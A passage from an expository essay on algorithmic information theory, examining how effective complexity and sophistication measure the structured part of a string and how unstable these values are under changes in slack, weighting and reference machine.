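### The charge of subjectivity

The philosopher James McAllister objects to this feature in *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content* (2003). He argues that a string has no unique effective complexity. If the string has a physical interpretation, as a set of measurements does, its effective complexity depends on the practical and cognitive interests of the people who study it. He concludes that effective complexity is not a suitable measure of information content.

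Hartle and Gell-Mann's text predates this objection but contains an answer to it. They describe effective complexity as the length of the shortest description of an object's *perceived* regularities, which concedes that someone has to perceive them. But they add that minimizing the total information optimizes the choice of regularities, which makes the resulting value "less subjective". Overlooking a real pattern leaves the entropy higher than it needs to be, and mistaking an accident for a pattern adds more to the complexity than it removes from the entropy, as when the biologist adds 20 bits of complexity to remove 1 bit of entropy.

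That works against many arbitrary choices, but not all. Moving 1,000 bits of the index into the model leaves the total unchanged, so the preference for the simplest ensemble has to rule out that move. Hartle and Gell-Mann also list choices that come before any minimization: the level of detail at which we describe the object, the language, the knowledge we take for granted, and how we encode the description in bits.

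Gell-Mann and Lloyd's own application shows a further limit of minimizing total information. The possible histories of a quantum universe can be divided into alternatives in many ways, and they wanted low total information to pick out the divisions in which events follow nearly classical laws. This fails in a case they call pathological, where the only question at each moment is whether the universe is in its given quantum state. The description is short and the answer is certain, so the total is very small, but the division doesn't describe planets or rivers. They conclude that a small total is not sufficient and that they need to restrict the permitted sets of histories, perhaps by requiring locality. That restriction has to come from physics, because the minimization doesn't supply it.

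The reply defends the version of the measure without constraints. A constraint matters only when it rules out the ensemble that the minimization would have chosen. Once Gell-Mann and Lloyd add constraints to keep everything from coming out simple, McAllister is right that the value is no longer a property of the string alone. It also depends on a list of features to be explained, and two investigators who agree on the list (and on δ, Δ and the reference computer) will get the same number.

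The list can also add only a limited amount to the effective complexity of a random string. Ay and colleagues extend their theorem to constrained ensembles. They assume that a program can check whether a given string meets the constraint, that x itself meets it, and that any mixture of permitted ensembles is also permitted. The effective complexity of an incompressible string is then at most log n + O(log log n) + K(C), where K(C) is the length of the shortest program that does the checking, provided that the slack also grows by K(C). The proof is the same as before, except that the uniform distribution now covers only the n-bit strings that meet the constraint. An observer can therefore give 10,000 coin tosses a high effective complexity only by choosing a constraint that is about that complex itself.

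## How far do the values move when the allowed slack changes?

Whoever applies sophistication or effective complexity chooses the slack. For the light-following animal, the choice hardly matters, because its regular part stays at about 100 bits until the slack reaches about 7,042 bits. For some other strings, a few extra bits of slack reduce the value from nearly the string's full length to almost nothing.

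### The size of the collapse

Antunes and Fortnow suspected that a small change in slack could change the value drastically. Antunes and colleagues later proved it. There is a constant e such that, for every large enough slack c, infinitely many strings x satisfy

soph_c(x) − soph_(c + e log c)(x) ≥ ¾ |x|,

where |x| is the length of x. The increase in slack, e log c, depends on c but not on x. So we can fix c at 1,000, say, and the same increase of some fixed number of bits will remove three quarters of the length from strings as long as we like. Three quarters is not the limit either. Any fraction 1 − ε will do if the increase is on the order of log(c/ε) bits.

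Set-sophistication, which uses finite sets as models, can collapse almost completely, but the increase in slack that causes this grows with the string's length. For every c, infinitely many strings have a set-sophistication of at least |x| − e log |x| at slack c and at most e log |x| at slack c + e log |x|, where e is a constant. If e were 2, a string of a million bits could go from 999,960 bits to 40 when the slack grew by 40. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), which studies the patterns that form and fade as coffee and cream mix, reports that critics call sophistication "brittle" for this reason.

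### How to build such a string

The proof of the three-quarters theorem finds its string by elimination. Fix c and a large number k, and list all strings of length k + log k + 2. Then run all programs in parallel and mark strings in the list under two rules:

- When a program shorter than k − c bits prints a string in the list, mark that string.
- When a program shorter than k − c bits has halted on every input that keeps program and input together under k bits, mark everything it printed on those inputs.

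The candidate is always the first unmarked string in the list. If it is marked, the next unmarked string replaces it. The rules mark fewer than (k + 1) × 2^(k+1) strings in all, and the list is longer than that, so there is always a candidate, and eventually one string, x, remains the candidate for good.

By construction, x has no program shorter than k − c bits, and no two-part code for x with a model shorter than k − c bits has a total length under k. But x does have a one-part description of about k − c bits. A program can rerun the elimination and stop after the candidate's last change, so the only extra input it needs is the number of changes. A program that triggers the rule for total programs marks all its outputs at once, so it changes the candidate at most once. Fewer than 2^(k−c) programs can trigger either rule, so the number of changes fits in about k − c bits.

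If k = 1,000,000 and c = 100, then, ignoring small constants, x has 1,000,022 bits and its shortest program has about 999,900. With a slack a little under 100, the two-part code must stay under 1,000,000 bits, so its model needs at least 999,900 bits. With a slack a little over 100, the code can have 1,000,000 bits, and much shorter models qualify.

The slack is not quite enough to allow Koppel's copying program, which needs all 1,000,022 bits of x as input. Antunes and colleagues save most of the 22 extra bits. Their program contains the first i bits of x, and the input contains the rest except for the last 16 bits or so. The number i, given by where the program ends and the input begins, encodes those last bits, so neither part has to store them. If i can be anything up to 125,000, it can encode about 16 bits. The program is then at most 125,000 bits long, so the sophistication has fallen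 by about 875,000 bits. Another 20 bits or so of slack would allow the copying program and reduce the sophistication to a few bits.

The string x has a regularity, even though compressing it saves only 100 bits out of a million, or 0.01%. Fewer than one string in 2^100 can be compressed by that much, so coin tosses would practically never produce x. The small saving is therefore not a good reason to prefer the larger slack. But the only models that capture any of the regularity are almost as long as x, so the regular part is either nearly the whole string or very little of it, depending on the slack.

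### Strings without a corner

The string x at least has two clear candidates for its regular part. Vereshchagin (2009), in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistic Revisited*, described strings that have a whole range of candidates, and concluded that the minimal sufficient statistic is "not well defined" for them.

The construction relies on the theorem that Kolmogorov's curve can take almost any shape, so we can choose the curve first and be sure that some string has it, up to logarithmic terms. In the version given in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Vereshchagin, 2010), the curve is a straight line that leaves the sufficiency line at a very small angle. The string has length 2k and complexity k. Among sets whose index takes j bits, the simplest one that contains the string has a complexity of

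k − jk/(k + α),

for any j up to k + α. On the sufficiency line the complexity would be k − j. The two lines start at the same point and are only α bits apart at the far end.

Let k = 1,000,000 and α = 1,000, and ignore logarithmic terms. Shortening the model by 1,000 bits then lengthens the index by 1,001 bits, so the total grows by one bit. At slack ε, the simplest model has k − εk/α = 1,000,000 − 1,000ε bits.

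| Slack | Bits for the simplest model | Bits for the index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 990,000 | 10,010 | 1,000,010 |
| 100 | 900,000 | 100,100 | 1,000,100 |
| 500 | 500,000 | 500,500 | 1,000,500 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |

Each extra bit of slack removes 1,000 bits of supposed meaning. The arithmetic is like that of a rulebook with 1,000 rules, each of which takes 1,000 bits to state and shortens the index by 1,001 bits. Each rule therefore saves just one bit overall, so a slack of 400 lets us drop 400 rules. We have no reason to choose a slack of 400 over 401.

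The logarithmic terms add to the uncertainty. For a string of this size, log k is about 20, and the theorem fixes the curve only to within some multiple of that. Since each bit of slack changes the model size by 1,000 bits, the size of the regular part is uncertain by tens of thousands of bits even after we choose a slack.

In *Algorithmic statistics and useful information* (2015), a set of lecture slides, Vereshchagin calls the definition of a minimal sufficient statistic "quite vague" for this reason. He adopts a convention that excludes strings whose curves leave the sufficiency line too gradually. It would not exclude the animal's record, because that curve jumps 7,042 bits away from the line at a single point. The convention is reasonable for proving theorems, but it doesn't help someone who already has a string and wants to know its regular part.

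### Charging for slack

Antunes and Fortnow's remedy was to charge for slack instead of fixing it in advance. They defined the coarse sophistication of x as the smallest possible sum of sophistication and slack:

csoph(x) = min over c of [soph_c(x) + c].

A larger slack may allow a shorter model, but each bit of slack now adds as much to the sum as a bit of the model. If we shift the curve by up to s bits in slack and s bits in model size, the smallest sum therefore changes by at most 2s, even when the curve drops sharply. For example, *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* compares sophistication with a "naïve" version that requires only that x be typical in the model. The coarse forms of the two agree to within order log n, with no separate allowance for a shift in slack.

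For the animal, coarse sophistication is still about 100 bits, because extra slack doesn't shrink the model enough to be worthwhile until it reaches 7,042 bits. For the million-bit string from the marking construction, it is a little over 120 bits, the slack needed to allow the copying program. For the straight-line string, it is about 1,000 bits, nearly all of it slack, since the model has shrunk to almost nothing. Coarse sophistication is stable, but it no longer measures the size of any model.

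Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, objects that coarse sophistication fails to do justice to the most sophisticated strings. Suppose a string has 1,000,000 bits and a complexity of 900,000, and no set much simpler than the string itself gives any saving over quoting the string in full. Its sophistication then stays at about 900,000 bits for every slack below 100,000. But its coarse sophistication is only about 100,000 bits, because the set of all strings of that length is very simple and qualifies as a model once the slack reaches 100,000 bits. The same argument limits the coarse sophistication of every n-bit string x to about n/2. The model can always be the string itself, which has complexity K(x), or the set of all n-bit strings, which needs n − K(x) bits of slack, and one of these two quantities is at most n/2.

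Bédard proposes setting the slack to zero. This would be too strict with ordinary two-part codes, because they also encode where the model ends. The shortest program for x need not contain this information, and the number of bits needed to encode it varies from model to model for reasons unrelated to structure. So Bédard instead uses the running time of the shortest program for x, measured on a scale that turns enormous running times into numbers of bits.

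The resulting definition has no adjustable parameter, but it is still unstable. It equals what Bauwens had called m-sophistication, with the slack set to zero. Bauwens proved that, for infinitely many strings, adding a constant to the slack lowers m-sophistication by all but about 4 log |x| bits of the string's length. Bédard replies that even a one-bit drop is significant on this scale, because it shows that the string shares a great deal of information with the halting problem. But switching to another reference computer can also change program lengths by a constant, so a definition that depends on single bits is hard to separate from the choice of computer.

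### The weight on the penalty

Coarse sophistication adds a penalty of exactly one bit for each bit of slack. Antunes and colleagues credit Vereshchagin with the objection that a slight change in the weight of this penalty can have drastic effects.

The straight-line string with α = k shows what can happen. Let k again be 1,000,000. At slack ε the simplest model has k − ε bits, so each bit of slack buys exactly one bit of model. The sum is 1,000,000 at every slack from zero to 1,000,000, and all the models on the curve tie. If we multiply the slack by a weight w before adding it, the sum becomes

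1,000,000 + (w − 1)ε.

With w = 1.001, the sum is smallest at zero slack, and the chosen model is the whole million-bit description of the string. With w = 0.999, the sum is smallest at a slack of 1,000,000, and the chosen model has almost no bits. The smallest sum changes only from 1,000,000 to 999,000.

That last number holds in general. Raising the weight by 0.1% raises each candidate's sum by at most 0.1%, so it raises the smallest sum by at most 0.1% too. The objection therefore matters little for coarse sophistication as a score, but it is serious if we want to know which part of the string is regular, which was the purpose of splitting the description.

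Although model and slack are both measured in bits, model bits measure structure and slack bits measure wasted length, so the shared unit does not determine how much waste a simpler model is worth or justify a weight of 1. For straight-line strings, the weight also never selects a model between the extremes. The sum selects the whole string when the weight is above k/α and almost nothing when it is below. With α = 1,000, this critical weight is 1,000, so a weight of 1 gives a stable choice only because it always selects the empty end.

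### Keeping the whole curve

Antunes and colleagues instead conclude from their theorem that a string's sophistication is a function of the slack, like Kolmogorov's structure function, rather than a single number. Vereshchagin and Shen similarly describe the whole field of algorithmic statistics as assigning each object a curve, where Kolmogorov complexity assigns a number, and they note that several different definitions lead to approximately the same curve.

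The curve of value against slack is stable even where the value at a single slack is not. When two definitions place the same sharp drop at slightly different slacks, their values are far apart between those two points, but shifting one curve slightly along the slack axis makes the two coincide.

A curve can also show structure at several levels. Bédard, building on work with Geoffroy Bergeron, suggests that each sudden drop in a string's curve represents a new idea about the data. Suppose the animal's 500 lapses fall at the same 50 positions in every block of 1,000 trials, and that describing this cycle takes 30 bits on top of the 100 bits for the light rule. Listing the 50 positions takes about 282 bits, so the whole record now takes about 412 bits. Its sophistication is 130 bits at any slack up to about 2,546, which is how much longer the description gets if we ignore the cycle. Beyond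 that it is 100 bits, until the slack reaches about 9,588 and even the light rule is no longer needed. The curve shows both levels and how much each shortens the description, whereas a single value would tell us about only one of them.

Changing the slack can reverse the ranking of two objects. At a slack of 100 bits, the straight-line string with α = 1,000 has a regular part of 900,000 bits and the light-following animal has one of 100 bits. At a slack of 1,000 bits, the animal's regular part is still 100 bits, but the string's is almost zero. There is therefore no single answer to which object contains more structure, or to Koppel's question about the minimal amount of planning behind a string.

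A curve also doesn't identify a single regular part, because it includes a model for each slack. If two rival rules for an animal's behavior appear at different points on the curve, we can't tell from the curve which rule to call the animal's own. This matters little for the animal in our example, because its curve has such a sharp corner that we can report 100 bits along with the range of slack over which that figure holds. For the straight-line strings, any single figure would only reflect our choice of slack.

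### The same instability in effective complexity

Effective complexity collapses as well. Apart from the effect of the typicality parameter δ, its curve differs from that of set-sophistication only by a shift of order log |x|, which can't remove a sharp drop as long as the drop isn't too close to zero slack. By the theorem on the shapes of curves, we can pick a string whose set-sophistication falls from nearly |x| to nearly zero at a slack of, say, 100 log |x|. With δ = 0, the string's effective complexity makes the same fall within a range of Δ on the order of log |x| bits.

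A positive δ acts as extra slack. This came to only about 30 bits for the animal, but it can empty the regular part of other strings. Take the straight-line string with k = 1,000,000 and α = 1,000, and set Δ = 0 so that there is no other slack. The far end of this string's curve is a very simple set that contains the string and has an index of 1,001,000 bits, which is 1,000 bits too long. We can avoid this with an ensemble that gives a probability of 0.2% to one irrelevant string, such as a row of zeros, and spreads the other 99.8% evenly over the set. Its entropy is about 0.998 × 1,001,000, or 999,000 bits, which leaves roughly 1,000 bits for describing the ensemble. The description needs less than that, so the total information stays below 1,000,000 bits.

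Whether our string is typical for this ensemble depends on δ. The string's probability is about 2^(−1,001,000). With δ = 0.01, a string is typical if its probability is at least about 2^(−1,009,000), so ours qualifies. Its effective complexity is therefore close to zero, whatever the value of Δ. With δ = 0 and a small Δ, it would be close to 1,000,000 bits. For a string of this complexity, a 1% tolerance allows about 10,000 bits of slack, ten times as much as it takes to reduce the regular part to almost nothing.

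## Which objects score high, and what does their regular part contain?

The row of ones, the coin tosses and the light-following animal all have small regular parts. So far, we have found large regular parts only in strings built for a proof, and those parts often vanished when the slack grew by a few bits. Other strings keep a large regular part over a wide range of slack, and the way they are built explains what that part contains.

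### Non-stochastic strings

A string is stochastic if it is typical in some simple set. More exactly, x is (α, β)-stochastic if it is typical, to within β bits, in some finite set of complexity at most α. Kolmogorov asked at a 1973 conference in Tallinn whether some strings are typical only in very complex sets.

A random choice from a simple set almost always gives a stochastic string, because most members of any set are typical in it. Vereshchagin and Shen also prove that a total program, which halts on every input, turns stochastic strings into stochastic strings, apart from a loss of about the length of the program. A short program can therefore turn a stochastic string into a non-stochastic one only if it runs forever on some other inputs. The interpreter is such a program. It turns the shortest program for a non-stochastic string, which is incompressible and therefore stochastic, into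 the string itself.

Alexander Shen proved that non-stochastic strings exist. Vladimir V'yugin later added further results, as did Gács and colleagues. Shen's argument for a string of a million bits goes as follows.

1. Consider every finite set that takes at most 300,000 bits to describe and has at most 2^699,000 members. There are fewer than 2^300,001 such sets, so together they contain fewer than 2^999,001 strings.
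2. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, so some of them are in none of these sets. Let u be the first of these in alphabetical order.
3. Of all the programs of at most 300,000 bits that eventually halt, take the slowest. By the time it halts, so have all the others, and we can list the sets and find u. This slowest program and a few numbers of about 20 bits each therefore describe u, which puts K(u) at about 300,000.
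4. Any set that contains u and takes at most 300,000 bits to describe must have more than 2^699,000 members. An index in it takes more than 699,000 bits, although u has a description of about 300,000. So u is atypical by about 399,000 bits in every such set.

The simplest set in which u is typical is therefore about as complex as u itself, and the regular part of u is its entire shortest description. The regular part stays that large until the slack reaches about 399,000 bits.

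For a string of length n and complexity k, Shen's method gives a shortfall of about n − 2k bits in every simpler set. Gács and colleagues raised this to about n − k, the largest possible. With the numbers above, the shortfall rises from about 400,000 bits to about 700,000.

The most extreme strings of this kind are called antistochastic. Bédard describes a result, proved by Alexey Milovanov, that such strings can be restored after many of their bits are erased. If an antistochastic string has a million bits and a complexity of 600,000, a program can restore any 400,000 erased bits from the remaining 600,000 and a few dozen or so extra bits. In an ordinary random string, erased bits can't be recovered from the rest.

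Ay and colleagues used the theorem of Gács and colleagues to find strings whose effective complexity is close to their length. For every n and every choice of δ and Δ, some string of length n has an effective complexity greater than

(1 − δ)n − (1 + 2δ) log n − O(log log n).

The last term also lowers the bound by a little over 4 bits for each bit of slack. For n = 1,000,000, δ = 0 and Δ = 100, the bound is about 999,570 bits, less a constant. With δ = 0.01 it is still close to 990,000, so the 1% tolerance that emptied the regular part of the straight-line string has little effect here. When n is large, these strings can be compressed by more than the slack, so the theorem that gives random strings a low score does not apply to them.

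### A cheap model for everything quickly computed

Computing u from its short description takes a very long time, because the computation can't end until the slowest of an enormous number of programs finishes. Most strings we care about come from processes that finish quickly, and Ay and colleagues argue that all such strings have a low score.

Suppose a k-bit program outputs the string x and halts within f(k) steps, where f is a fast-growing function with a short definition, such as f(k) = 2^k.

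1. Run every program of at most k bits for f(k) steps, and let S be the set of all their outputs. This procedure always ends, because it stops any program that is still running after f(k) steps. It never has to find out whether that program would have halted.
2. To list S, a program needs only an interpreter, the number k and the definition of f. So K(S) is at most K(k) + K(f) plus a constant.
3. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so S has fewer than 2^(k+1) members, and an index in S takes at most k + 1 bits.
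4. Since x is in S, it has a two-part code of about k + K(k) + K(f) bits, plus a constant.
5. If k is close to C(x), this total is close to the length of the shortest description. S then qualifies as a model at a modest slack, so the regular part of x is at most about K(k) + K(f) bits, plus a constant.

For k = 1,000,000, K(k) is at most about 30 bits. The time limit f(k) is a number with about 300,000 digits, which is far more steps than any physical computer could take.

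The argument does not depend on what the program for x does. Suppose a 300,000-bit program contains a detailed map, a grammar and thousands of irregular verbs, and prints a million-bit travel guide in one second. If no shorter program prints the guide, all 300,000 bits are needed. The regular part of the guide is still no larger than that of a million coin tosses. S contains the output of every fast program of the same length, and the guide is a typical member, so the map, the grammar and the verbs are all in the index.

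Koppel's version gives an even smaller value. We excluded the interpreter when we defined sophistication because it doesn't halt on every input, but an interpreter with a time limit does. It runs its input d as a program for up to f(|d|) steps and prints nothing if the time runs out. It doesn't need to contain k because it can measure the length of d. So once the slack is large enough to cover the length of this program, every quickly computed string has a sophistication of at most that length.

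The figure of 100 bits for the light-following animal therefore depends on the length of the clocked interpreter, which can also serve as a model of the animal, with the entire 2,958-bit description as its input. If the interpreter takes 150 bits, the light rule remains the simplest model. If it takes 80 bits, it replaces the light rule as soon as the slack reaches 80. An animal with a 5,000-bit rule would lose nearly all of its regular part in either case, unless the slack were too small to cover the interpreter, because the interpreter's length doesn't grow with the rule.

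### Logical depth and the Busy Beaver

The same argument implies that a string with a high score has no fast program close to the shortest length. Charles Bennett's logical depth of x at significance s, written Depth_s(x), is the running time of the fastest program for x that is at most s bits longer than the shortest one. Bennett illustrates the value of depth with a table of the positions of the moon and planets for the next hundred years. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating the later positions.

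Ay and colleagues state the result for strings that satisfy K(x) + w ≥ C(x) + K(C(x)) for some small w, as most strings do. Suppose the slack is at least w + s + K(s) + K(f) plus a constant, and the effective complexity of x at that slack is greater than

K(C(x)) + K(s) + K(f) + a constant.

Then Depth_s(x) is greater than f(C(x)). For a string with a complexity of a million bits, the first term is at most about 30. The function f can be a tower of powers whose height is its argument, since this has a short definition. So, apart from the constants, a score slightly above 30 bits implies an astronomically long computation. Ay and colleagues compare this threshold to a phase transition. Below it, the depth can be large or small. Coin tosses are just below it, and a program that copies them out is about as fast as any program could be.

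To describe how the score grows with depth, we measure such running times with the Busy Beaver function B(m), the longest running time of any halting program of at most m bits. B grows faster than any computable function. If a computable function g were always at least as large as B, we could decide whether any m-bit program halts by running it for g(m) steps, since a program still running after that would never halt. No program can decide this for all programs, so no such g exists.

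The inverse of B converts a running time of N steps into the length, in bits, of the shortest program that halts after at least N steps. A short program can count to 2^(2^1,000,000), so even that running time converts to only a few dozen bits, plus a constant. Applying this inverse to logical depth gives the Busy Beaver depth.

Antunes and colleagues proved that sophistication and Busy Beaver depth are the same function of the slack, up to terms of order log |x| in both the value and the slack.

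- Suppose a total program p prints x from an input d. Another program can run p on every input of the same length as d and wait for the slowest run to finish, which it must, because p is total. This program takes longer than p needs to print x, and it is only about log |x| bits longer than p. So the Busy Beaver depth of x is not much more than its sophistication.
- Suppose instead that a near-shortest program prints x, and that some program q runs at least as long. We can run q, count its steps, and use the count as the time limit in the set S. The resulting model takes about |q| + O(log |x|) bits. So the sophistication of x is not much more than its Busy Beaver depth.

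In the second half, the model is essentially a clock. A simple formula can set the clock for travel guides and coin tosses, so their models are short. For u, the clock has to run about as long as the slowest halting programs of 300,000 bits, and no description much shorter than that can set it. The table compares four strings of a million bits each, leaving out constants.

| String | Shortest program | Running time | Regular part |
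|---|---|---|---|
| A row of ones | a few dozen bits | short | at most 30 bits |
| Coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | short | at most 30 bits |
| The travel guide | 300,000 bits | short | at most 30 bits |
| Shen's string u | 300,000 bits | about B(300,000) | about 300,000 bits |

Koppel had already proved a closer match between sophistication and depth for infinite sequences, using a different definition of depth. *Sophistication as Randomness Deficiency* (Mota, Aaronson and colleagues, 2013) starts from naive sophistication, which requires only typicality, and derives another formulation of Busy Beaver depth from it.

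The theorem also fulfills a plan of Kolmogorov's. In the paper that introduced Kolmogorov complexity, he mentioned objects whose short programs all take unrealistically long to run. He promised to study them further, but that study never appeared. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that non-stochastic strings are objects of this kind.

### Halting information in the model

The regular part of u has to contain information that can be used to set an enormously long time limit. The number of halting programs is enough. Bédard explains that if we know how many programs of at most j bits halt, we can work out which ones do. We run them all in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. The number has only about j bits, but it lets us answer about 2^(j+1) yes-or-no questions.

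Vereshchagin and Shen use a closely related number, the count N of strings with complexity at most m. Running all programs of at most m bits in parallel and listing each new output as it appears eventually produces all N strings. They write N as a sum of distinct powers of 2 and cut the list into blocks of those sizes, largest first. If N were 13, which is 8 + 4 + 1, or 1101 in binary, the first block would contain the first eight strings, the second block the next four, and the third block the last string.

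Each block is a model for the strings in it. Suppose x is the tenth string to appear, so that it falls in the block of four. To list this block, a program waits until 12 strings have appeared and keeps the last four. It needs only the first two binary digits of N to get the number 12. In general, listing a block of 2^j strings requires the first m − j digits of N, and giving the index of x in the block requires j bits, for a total of about m. If m is C(x), the block is therefore a sufficient statistic, up to a term of order log m.

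More than half of the strings are in the first block, which has a very short description. Strings near the end of the list, including those like u, are in small blocks, and their models need nearly all the digits of N.

These blocks can replace any other model. For every model A of a string x, Vereshchagin and Shen find a block that contains x. Up to logarithmic terms, the block is no more complex than A and gives a two-part code no longer than A's. A program needs only a few extra bits to compute the block from A. They also prove that a block of complexity i contains the same information, up to logarithmic terms, as the number of strings with complexity at most i.

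The content of a large regular part hardly depends on the string if the string's curve falls steeply just before reaching the sufficiency line. For example, if two unrelated strings have such curves and minimal sufficient statistics of 300,000 bits each, their models contain the same 300,000 bits of halting information, apart from logarithmic terms. The differences between the strings are in the index. Where the curve falls by exactly one bit for each bit added to the model, models of equal size can differ. For example, the left and right halves of a random string are equally good models of it but have nothing in common.

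Vereshchagin and Shen consider an old recording, digitized with its dust and scratches. Two different recordings could have the same minimal sufficient statistic, and the information in it would have more to do with computability theory than with music. They write that this "looks like a failure," because they had hoped the statistic would contain the original sound and the general character of the noise, leaving the exact scratches to the index. In that case, finding the statistic would amount to restoring the recording.

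In practice, a recording would probably fail in the opposite way. If a program near the shortest length can reproduce the recording quickly, the clocked set is a sufficient model. The regular part then shrinks to a few dozen bits plus a constant, and the melody goes into the index with the scratches. The melody would be in the regular part only if it fit in that small number of bits or if the slack were too small for the clocked set to qualify.

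The string itself also contains the halting information. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that, for every string x of n bits and every i up to n, either x is typical in a set with a complexity of about i bits, or x shares at least i bits of information with the number of strings of complexity at most n, up to terms of order log n. A string with a regular part of 300,000 bits therefore shares about 300,000 bits of information with the halting problem, which is why random processes practically never produce one.

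These theorems give little information about a regular part as small as the light rule. Their logarithmic terms may come to several times 12 bits for a description of 2,958 bits, so they could be as large as the rule.

### Two minimal models for one string

Two minimal models can contain the same information even though only one is a sensible description of the string. Vereshchagin gives the example of a string yz, with a structured part y and a noisy part z. Ignoring logarithmic terms, suppose y has 2,000 bits and a complexity of 1,000. It is constructed much like u, as the first string outside a collection of simple sets. Suppose z is 1,000 bits of noise, random even given y. Then yz has 3,000 bits and a complexity of 2,000.

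The obvious model is the set A of all 3,000-bit strings that begin with y, which leaves out the string's noise. Describing A takes 1,000 bits, and giving the string's index in A takes another 1,000.

The rival set B contains everything in A and also every 3,000-bit string that has a program shorter than 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2^1,000 such strings, so B is at most twice as large as A, and the index grows by at most one bit. B is also no more complex than A, because the number of halting programs shorter than 1,000 bits is enough to compute y and to list all the added strings. So both sets are minimal sufficient statistics for yz.

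A describes yz as a string that begins with y, and B describes it as a string that begins with y or has a short program. The second condition is irrelevant to yz, which has no short program. When we removed a random record from the animal's set S, the code length grew by 2,858 bits, so we could detect the irrelevant detail. We can't detect it from the code length here, because the list of strings added to A to form B follows from halting information that y already contains.

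Vereshchagin separates the two with a different test. If we remove m bits of pure noise from a string, the structure function of what remains should be that of the original string with the first m bits of index length cut off. Only A passes this test. For example, y belongs to a set that takes 500 bits to describe and 1,500 bits to index, but any collection of sets that contains B itself and has fewer than 2^2,000 members takes about 1,000 bits to describe.

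### Strong statistics

Vereshchagin's remedy, which builds on an observation of Shen's, is to require that a short total program, meaning one that halts on every input, can compute the model from the string. The total complexity of a model A given a string x, written CT(A | x), is the length of the shortest total program that prints A when given x. A sufficient statistic A is strong if CT(A | x) is small.

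The set A of strings that begin with y is strong because a short program that halts on every input can compute A from yz. The program keeps the first 2,000 bits of its input and lists every possible ending. B is not strong. A short program can find B from yz by extracting the halting information in y, but no short program that finds B from yz halts on every input. This follows from Vereshchagin's proof that every strong sufficient statistic passes the test on structure functions, which B fails.

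Strong sufficient statistics are also more closely related to minimal ones. By a theorem of Georgij Chelnokov, we can compute a minimal sufficient statistic from any strong sufficient one whose set is no larger, using only a few extra bits. So a strong model that includes some noise still contains nearly all the information in the minimal one. If one of two minimal sufficient statistics is strong, a short total program can compute it from the other.

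The new requirement doesn't remove the halting information, however. The model A is strong, and it is equivalent to y, whose 1,000 bits are halting information. The travel guide's regular part also stays as small as before. A total program may ignore x and print a fixed set, so any model with a short description is strong, including the set of all outputs of fast programs.

Some strings score higher when the statistic must be strong. Every string x has a strong sufficient statistic, because the singleton {x} is always strong, but the simplest strong one can be far more complex than the simplest ordinary one. In 2010, Vereshchagin left open whether a minimal sufficient statistic always has a strong counterpart of about the same complexity. Antunes and colleagues report that the strong version of sophistication can be much larger than the ordinary one, and that some statistical experiments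 have a non-negligible probability of producing strings with large values. Requiring strong statistics settles the choice between A and B, but it gives up a useful property of the original measure, under which chance almost never produces a large regular part.

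## Do the values depend on the choice of machine and of models?

Every figure so far assumes a fixed reference machine, the computer or programming language whose programs we measure. Changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) argue in *Two Problems for Sophistication* that sophistication has no such guarantee. They use "sophistication" for all measures that count only the structure in an object, and they conclude that many existing proposals are unsound.

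### What the invariance theorem covers

The guarantee for Kolmogorov complexity is the invariance theorem. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives it for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. For any Turing machine T there is a constant b such that, for every string x,

C_U(x) ≤ C_T(x) + b.

Here U is the reference machine, which can run any other machine when given that machine's number, called its index. The constant b is the length of T's index, and it plays the same role as the compiler did for LISP and Java.

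Some machines that can run all the others lack this property. The lecture notes describe one that reads its input from the length of a row of ones. A 20-bit input can require a row of about a million ones, and the difference grows with the length of the input, so no constant covers it. The theorem needs a machine that doesn't require such long inputs, and all the reference machines below meet that condition.

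The theorem is about total length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), a study of training objectives for neural networks, proves a counterpart for two-part codes: there is a class of universal codes that all compress any dataset equally well, up to a constant. Neither result determines where the model ends and the remaining bits begin, which is what sophistication measures.

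In a talk on their paper, *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem and colleagues list their requirements for a measure of sophistication. It should capture structural information, have no upper limit, and be able to be lower than Kolmogorov complexity by any amount. Above all, it should not depend on the reference machine. If changing the machine can greatly change the value, they argue, the measure is an arbitrary function of the data rather than a property of it.

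### Reading the model off the shortest program

A program for U consists of the index of some machine followed by an input for that machine. The most direct way to define the regular part is to take the shortest program for x and measure the length of its index. *Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set* (Adriaans, 2012) does this, choosing the shortest index when several programs tie, and argues that this length is an objective measure of the structure in a string.

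But the length of an index depends on how the machines are numbered, and *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) points out that every universal machine comes with its own numbering. Bloem and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme example, a machine V that runs machine number i only after reading 2^i zeros and a one. To run machine number 50, V needs more than 10^15 bits. For a machine that normally takes 400 bits to describe, V would need more bits than the observable universe can store.

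V is still a good reference machine for Kolmogorov complexity. Some efficient universal machine has a number, j, and V can run it after reading 2^j zeros and a one, so V's complexities exceed the usual ones by at most 2^j + 1 bits. But this also makes the split between the regular part and the input uninformative. For nearly every long string, the shortest program on V starts with the index of an efficient universal machine, and everything specific to the string is in the input. If we forbid universal machines as models, the size of the regular part depends on how wasteful the numbering is.

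A numbering can also make an index too short. Adriaans discusses what Gell-Mann called the nickname problem, in which the reference machine gives some universal machine a one-bit index, so the shortest code always uses that bit as its model. To avoid this, Adriaans assumed a "faithful" numbering, in which the length of an index is within a constant of the complexity of the machine it stands for. He proved that such numberings exist but that no program can compute one, and argued that the assumption is reasonable in almost all cases.

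Adriaans also considered the objection that the choice of U introduces a bias, and replied that the lengths could differ only by a constant. If another universal machine V has a much shorter program for x, we can put V's index in front of that program and run both on U. This preserves the total length, but it makes V the model and turns V's whole program, including its model, into input. Three years later Adriaans co-authored the paper that calls the project into question.

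A better repair is to measure a model's size by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints any index for the model, instead of by the length of its index. Vitányi had already built this into the definition for total functions. A change of machine then alters each model's size by at most a constant. This fixes the problem of inefficient numbering, but a shift of a few bits can still push a model across the slack limit, and the value can then jump as much as it does when the slack itself changes.

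### A short name for the clocked interpreter

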